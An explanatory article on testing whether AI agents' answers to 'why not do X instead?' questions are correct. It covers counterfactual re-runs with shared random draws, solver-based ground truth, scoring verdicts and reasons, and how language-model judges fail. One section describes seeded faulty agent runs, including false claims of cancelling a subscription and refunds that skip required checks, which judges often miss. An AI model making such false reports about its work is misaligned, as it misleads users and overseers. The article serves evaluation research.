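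A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and a program then picks one at random. It can do this by drawing a random number for each token from a particular bell-like distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and choosing the token with the highest value of

log probability + random draw

This picks each token exactly as often as its probability requires. It also separates the model's preferences, which the foil may change, from the luck of the draw, which can stay the same. Suppose the agent has to choose between "test" and "submit", and the draws are 0.20 and 1.00:

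| Situation | Probability of "test" | Value for "test" | Value for "submit" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 60% | −0.51 + 0.20 = −0.31 | −0.92 + 1.00 = 0.08 | submit |
| Foil that barely matters here | 65% | −0.43 + 0.20 = −0.23 | −1.05 + 1.00 = −0.05 | submit |
| Foil that matters a lot here | 90% | −0.11 + 0.20 = 0.09 | −2.30 + 1.00 = −1.30 | test |

When the agent reuses the old random draws, its choice changes only if the foil has shifted the probabilities far enough. With new draws, it would have picked "test" 65% of the time in the second row, and the two branches would often have diverged for reasons unrelated to the foil.

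The gain in precision depends on how often the two runs in a pair end the same way. In both rows below, the original succeeds in 17 of 20 pairs and the foil in 12.

| Pairs where only the original passed | Pairs where only the foil passed | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 25 points | −2 to 52 |
| 5 | 0 | 25 points | 6 to 44 |

Unrelated runs would typically give a result like the first row. If shared luck makes the two runs in a pair succeed or fail together, the result can look more like the second row, and the same 40 runs give stronger evidence. The formula is only approximate with so few pairs. If the two branches were equally good, five differing pairs would all favor the same branch one time in 16.

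Shared random draws also lose their effect as the text of the two runs diverges, because the same draw then applies to a different choice. A builder who uses a model through a commercial API usually can't set the draws and has to rely on more runs.

#### A method with a reliability guarantee

Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, apply this idea to a whole agent and its environment. Their user asks what would have happened with a different request. The agent, based on Llama 3 8B, sets up a mobile phone base station from an operator's written request, measures data speeds and delays, and reports back. The operator might then ask how the network would have performed with ten users instead of eight. The method works as follows:

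1. Keep the random draws the model used when it chose the original settings and wrote the original report.
2. Estimate the environment's luck, such as where the phones were and how much traffic they sent. A neural network, trained on many simulated runs, works this out from the settings and the measured results.
3. Run the agent on the changed request with the old draws, which gives new settings.
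4. Run a simulator with the new settings and the estimated luck.
5. Have the model write the new report, again with the old draws.

The researchers used a detailed emulation in place of a real network, which let them run the changed request under exactly the original conditions and learn the true answer. Over 100 test cases, their method's average error in data speed was 0.15, compared with 0.28 for re-running the emulated network under newly drawn random conditions. When GPT-4 was asked which report was closest to the true one, it picked their method's in 92 cases and the re-run's in 8. A simplified simulator given the original conditions did better than the full system without them. This suggests that for a question about one particular past event, knowing the circumstances can matter more than having a perfect copy of the system.

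A single estimate can still be wrong, so the researchers added a version that returns a small set of possible reports. It estimates the luck several times and writes a report for each estimate. It keeps a report only if its quality is high enough and it differs enough from those already kept, and it stops once the best one is good enough. The researchers set the three thresholds for these decisions using 150 cases whose true answers they knew.

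The guarantee comes from that last step. Suppose the user will accept sets that miss the truth 10% of the time. Thresholds with a true miss rate of 10% would fail on about 15 of the 150 cases, and would fail on 8 or fewer only about 3% of the time. If some thresholds fail on only 8, the researchers can be fairly confident that their true miss rate is below 10%. Because the researchers try many combinations of thresholds, they make the test stricter, and if no combination passes, the method returns no answer. In the experiments, the miss rate followed the chosen limit closely. Always drawing a fixed number of reports led to either too many misses or more reports than necessary.

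The guarantee holds on average over questions like those used to set the thresholds, not for any single answer. It requires only that at least one report in the set be close enough to the truth, as judged by another language model. A set of five very different reports can meet this requirement, although the user then learns mainly that the outcome is hard to know.

*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* covers drone navigation as well as the phone network. Nobody seems to have applied the method to agents that edit code or use websites. Setting the thresholds requires cases where the true answer is known, and a forkable software environment could provide them if its builder records every random draw. Estimating the environment's random draws would be harder, because there is no simulator of the web to train on.

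## Testing whether the answers are right

To find out how often an agent's "why not?" answers match, an evaluator needs questions with known true answers. The work has five steps:

1. Collect decision points from the agent's own runs, and save the plan, the record and a copy of the state at each one.
2. Write one or more foils for each decision point, both in the words a user would choose and as a constraint.
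3. Solve or run each foil to find out what it leads to, before reading any of the agent's answers.
4. Ask the agent the questions, and split each answer into its verdict, size and reason.
5. Score the three parts separately.

Writing the constraint next to the question settles which foil the answer must address. Some questions should stay ambiguous, because users ask ambiguous ones, and responses other than a verdict can also be good for those. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (2026) describes tests of an assistant that explains a planner's routes. For each question, the researchers note whether the assistant should answer, ask for clarification or refuse.

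### Establishing the truth

For tasks with exact rules, a solver can supply the true answers. It should work from a formal model that the agent never sees. If the agent and the evaluator share a formal model, as in Chen and colleagues' test, a mistake in that model can't lower the score.

Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*. They specified 50 planning tasks in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and had GPT-5 turn each one into prose, which they checked by hand. The agents saw only the prose. The researchers used the hidden PDDL model to check whether the rules allowed each action, whether the plan reached the goal, and whether any plan existed. In a "why not?" test built this way, an agent that re-plans has to write its own domain model from the prose, and any mistakes in that model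 count against its score.

For other tasks, the evaluator has to run the foils. This is possible in a game with an engine, such as Diplomacy, but not in a live market such as Polymarket.

When outcomes depend on chance, "equally good" is the verdict that takes the most runs to establish, because failing to find a difference between two plans doesn't show that there is none. If both plans succeed 85% of the time, it takes about 100 runs of each to narrow the 95% confidence interval for the difference in their success rates to ±10 percentage points. The runs of the original plan can be reused for every foil at the same decision point.

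### Why the mix of foils matters

Suppose an evaluator collects 40 foils, of which 30 are worse than the plan. One agent always answers "that would be worse". Another works out each answer and makes some mistakes.

| True verdict | Foils | Right answers, always defends | Right answers, works it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 30 | 30 | 22 |
| Impossible | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Equally good | 4 | 0 | 3 |
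| Better | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 40 | 30 (75%) | 30 (75%) |

Both agents score 75% overall, but the first gets every foil in the other three rows wrong, including the two where the user had found an improvement. Reporting results for each verdict shows this difference, as does averaging the four rates, which gives 25% for the first agent and 81% for the second.

The most common verdict varies by task. When most alternatives work as well as the plan, an agent that always answered "it makes no difference" would look accurate.

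Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested agents on 50 tasks, ten of which had no solution. An agent that never said "impossible" would therefore judge solvability correctly in 80% of the tasks. The agents recognised that a task had no solution in under 10% of their attempts at those ten, and they almost never called a solvable task impossible. One of the four models was Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so current agents probably do better.

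This bias is the opposite of GPT-4o's mistake about the degree plan, where it in effect ruled out a semester that was free. Agents may tend to assume that a task they are given is possible but that an alternative raised in a "why not?" question is impossible. The test therefore needs both impossible foils that look easy and possible foils that look forbidden.

A good way to get this variety is to ask the same question in situations where the true answer differs. For the van, "Why not C first?" can have any of the four verdicts:

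| Situation | Plan | True answer |
|---|---|---|
| The original problem | ABC, 50 minutes | Equally good (CBA, 50) |
| The van also has to take a parcel from A to B | ABC, 50 minutes | 20 minutes longer (CAB, 70) |
| The van has to reach A by minute 30 | ABC, 50 minutes | Impossible |
| The original problem, but the agent planned badly | ACB, 60 minutes | 10 minutes shorter (CBA, 50) |

The wording doesn't reveal the right answer, so an agent that answers from habit gets one in four right. The last row requires a plan with some waste in it. An evaluator can give the agent a poor plan to explain, but then there is no record of the agent making it. To test answers based on such a record, the evaluator has to collect poor plans that the agent made itself.

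### Scoring the three parts

| Part | When to score it | When it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Always | It is the true one of the four |
| Size | The foil is worse or better | It is within a margin that the evaluator fixed beforehand |
| Reason | The foil is impossible, worse or better | It passes the removal test described below |

Evaluators need to score "I don't know" separately from right and wrong answers. An agent that answers from its record will often say, truthfully, that it never considered the foil. Counting such replies as wrong rewards guessing, and counting them as right rewards never committing to an answer. The evaluator can report the share of questions the agent answered and its accuracy on those.

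Leaving out a reason, or the size of a difference, is also different from getting it wrong. "It takes longer" gives a user little help in choosing, but "it takes 20 minutes longer" may lead them to reject an alternative that adds only 10 minutes.

The poker study suggests that the agent should write its reply first, then put its verdict and size in fixed fields. The user reads only the reply, so the evaluator should also check a sample by hand to see that the reply and the fields agree.

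### Testing a reason by removing it

Suppose the van has to reach A by minute 30, and the agent says that visiting C first is impossible because of this deadline. To test the reason, the evaluator removes the deadline and solves the problem again. Visiting C first now takes 50 minutes, the same as the plan. Removing the deadline changed this option from impossible to equally good, so the deadline is a reason not to visit C first.

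Suppose the agent says that visiting C first is impossible because C is farthest away. The evaluator can move C to 14 minutes from the depot, so that B, at 15, is the farthest customer. A van that goes to C first still can't reach A before minute 34, so that route is still impossible and the agent's reason fails the test.

The result depends on how much the evaluator changes. If C were only 10 minutes from the depot, the van could go to C first and reach A exactly at minute 30. The length of the drive to C therefore matters, and an agent that said "the van needs 40 minutes to reach A by way of C" would have been right, but being the farthest customer doesn't matter in itself. To test a comparison like "farthest", the evaluator should make the smallest change that reverses it, because a large enough change would let almost any reason pass. To test a rule such as a deadline, the evaluator can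 simply remove it.

The test can also reject a true reason when there are two. Suppose the van must also reach B by minute 25. A van that goes to C first reaches B at minute 30 at the earliest, so it misses both deadlines, and lifting only one of them still leaves that route impossible. The evaluator then has to keep the deadline the agent named and lift the other. If going to C first is still impossible, the named deadline is enough to rule it out.

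When an answer compares the alternative with the original plan, the evaluator has to test both with the stated cause removed. If a new library seems to do worse than the original one because the installed Python is old, upgrading Python may change the results of both. The reason passes if the gap between them closes.

#### Removing a cause from an agent's run

Researchers already study agents by removing information the agents have seen. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) does this with agents that answer questions by searching. It deletes one of the ten documents the agent saw at a step, replays the run from there, and repeats this for every document at every step. Its main finding is that a document's apparent usefulness doesn't predict how much difference it makes to the run. The same may well be true of the reasons an agent gives.

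The researchers attribute every later difference in the agent's behavior to the missing document. This requires the agent's other random choices to stay the same, and even a small removal can completely change the rest of a run. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed a web agent's chosen action from its list of options and reran the agent. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in both runs in only 28% of pairs, and the pages it had reached shared only about half their words. The evaluator should therefore compare how the runs end, over many repetitions, instead of comparing two runs step by step.

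### What existing evaluations measure

Few evaluations of explanations check them against what the foil would have led to.

| Evaluation | What it scores | Does it measure match? |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Whether the new plan's cost equals the one in the expert's answer | Yes, for the verdict and size |
| Lera-Leri and colleagues | The share of the reasons in a minimal conflict that the explanation mentions | Partly, for the reason |
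| Gyevnár and colleagues | A language model's rating of correctness, compared with the researchers' own explanation | Indirectly |
| Mayne and colleagues | How much an explanation helps a reader predict the model's other answers | No |
| Vineis and colleagues | Whether the explanation agrees with the record of the run | No |
| Fouilhé and colleagues | Users' ratings, and the quality of the plans they reached | No |
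| *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* | The predicted effect of a changed order, compared with the game engine's | Yes, for the outcome |
| Farzaneh and colleagues | The predicted result of a changed request, compared with a re-run under the same random conditions | Yes, for the outcome |

Checking whether costs match comes closest to testing "why not?" answers, though a wrong constraint can still produce the right cost. Asking the same question in several situations would expose many of these errors automatically, because a wrong constraint is unlikely to produce the right cost every time.

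Lera-Leri and colleagues' score has two gaps. They tested the explanations only on questions that had a conflict to explain, which left out every foil as good as the plan, so the semester-3 mistake that motivates their paper could not have lowered a score. The solver also returns only one minimal conflict. If the van misses the deadlines at both A and B, and the solver returns the conflict containing A's deadline, an agent that correctly names B's deadline gets no credit.

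Tests that ask a reader to predict behaviour need a comparison with no explanation. In the test by Gyevnár and colleagues, the judge predicted a car's goal correctly 56% of the time without an explanation, and between 45% and 59% of the time with explanations from the five unaided models. There were few scenarios, so these explanations may have made no difference.

### Using a language model as the judge

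Reading hundreds of answers takes time, so evaluators often have a language model score them. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues object that such judges "are not verifiers", and two other studies from 2026 show how the judges' scores can mislead.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, simulated a customer-support desk where a scripted agent always follows the procedure. He then made 300 copies of its runs with a single fault in each, such as a refund without the required eligibility check, to be judged alongside 100 clean runs. For four of the six types of fault, the agent's final reply to the customer was identical to the one in the clean run.

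A judge based on Qwen2.5-14B saw only the customer's request and the final reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these four types of fault, which looks like partial success. But it flagged the clean originals equally often, so it had detected nothing. Mohammadi recommends reporting the difference between the two rates:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

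A smaller judge, based on Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 397 of the 400 runs. It caught 99% of the faults, but its paired discrimination was about zero.

When the larger judge saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of the faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the clean runs. But it rarely checked the reply. In 50 runs, Mohammadi had added one of four invented promises to the end of the reply. The judge always caught the one offering an apology and a voucher, but it caught the other three only once in 42 runs. In one case, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the record, and the judge passed the run with a confidence of 0.92.

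A majority vote over three judgements took three times as much compute and didn't help, because the judgements mostly missed the same faults. Both models are small and old, so a current judge would probably catch more. The comparison with clean originals is worth making for any judge.

Vineis and colleagues compared an automated judge's ratings of explanations of agent runs with human ratings. Of the explanations that a plain model wrote from the raw record, the humans were satisfied overall with 22% and the judge with 83%. Across all explanations, the judge rejected only 11 of the 33 that the humans rejected on overall quality.

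The judge did better when it could compare the explanations with a structured report of what the agent had done. It then rejected 14 of the 16 explanations that the humans considered unfaithful to the run, but also about 20 of the 70 that they had accepted.

Raw agreement hides such failures when answers, like foils, are mostly of one kind. The judge and the humans agreed 94% of the time on whether an explanation matched the report it came from, but the judge accepted all three explanations that the humans had rejected.

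A judge of "why not?" answers should therefore never have to work out the true answer itself. It can extract the verdict, size and reason from the agent's prose. Ordinary code can then compare the verdict and size with the results of solving or running the foil, and the evaluator can test the reason by removing the cause the agent named.

Evaluators can also test the judge on pairs of answers that differ in one part. For example, two answers may both say that starting at B takes 10 minutes longer, but one correctly attributes the delay to the road between A and C, while the other wrongly attributes it to B's distance from the depot. A judge that passes both or rejects both can't tell the right reason from the wrong one.

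### Comparing the methods on the same questions

No published study seems to compare free-form, record-based, predicted and re-planned answers to the same questions about a language-model agent, but several compare two or three related methods.

Vineis and colleagues compared free-form explanations with ones based on a structured record of the same runs. In 104 paired human ratings, covering 26 runs and four criteria, the record-based explanation did better 80 times and worse once, with 23 ties. The questions were about what the agent had done, so these ratings say nothing about foils. The language-model judge agreed about the direction, but on completeness it put the average advantage at 0.07 points on a four-point scale, compared with 0.85 in the human ratings. (The judge rated many more runs, so part of the difference may come from the sample.)

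Farzaneh and colleagues compared three ways of estimating what a phone network would have done under a different request. The average error in delay was 0.35 for a simulator given the estimated original conditions, 0.52 for a re-run of the emulated network under new random conditions, and 0.60 for the simulator under new random conditions. The three methods ranked the same way on errors in data speed. This comparison did not include free-form answers.

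The lunar rover study probably has the design closest to what is missing. It puts the same questions to several versions of one assistant, from a model with no tools or documents to one with both, and checks any language-model judge's scores against human labels. This separates what the tools contribute from what the model already knew. But the versions differ in the tools and documents they can use, not in whether they look up, predict or re-plan the alternative.

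The smallest experiment that would fill the gap needs about 80 questions on planning problems that a solver can finish in seconds, with 20 questions for each verdict:

1. Write the problems as formal models, turn them into prose, and show the agent only the prose.
2. Have the agent plan each problem, and save its record. Keep adding problems until there are 20 foils for each verdict. Foils better than the plan will be the hardest to find, so some problems must be difficult enough for the agent to plan badly.
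3. Put every question to four copies of the same agent. One answers from the conversation alone, one searches its record, one predicts the foil step by step, and one writes a domain model and calls a solver.
4. Score the verdict, size and reason, and add a fifth answerer that always says "worse".
5. Report the cost of each method alongside its accuracy.

This takes 320 answers, plus the solver's work. If a method gets 70% of the verdicts right, the 95% interval is about ±10 percentage points over all 80 questions, but ±20 over the questions that share a verdict. Comparing two methods question by question is more precise. If only one of the two is right on 20 questions, and the same method is right on 15 of those, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time.

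The evaluator should let the free-form copy reason without a length limit, since a current model may well solve small problems by reasoning alone. If it does, the evaluator has to use larger problems until the methods give different results.

The experiment favours the solver because every problem has an exact formal statement. A second round on software tasks would correct for this, using forks to determine the right answers. Testing twenty foils with 100 runs of each branch would take up to 4,000 runs, so it makes sense to start with the formal problems, which need less compute, and drop any method that does no better than always answering "worse".
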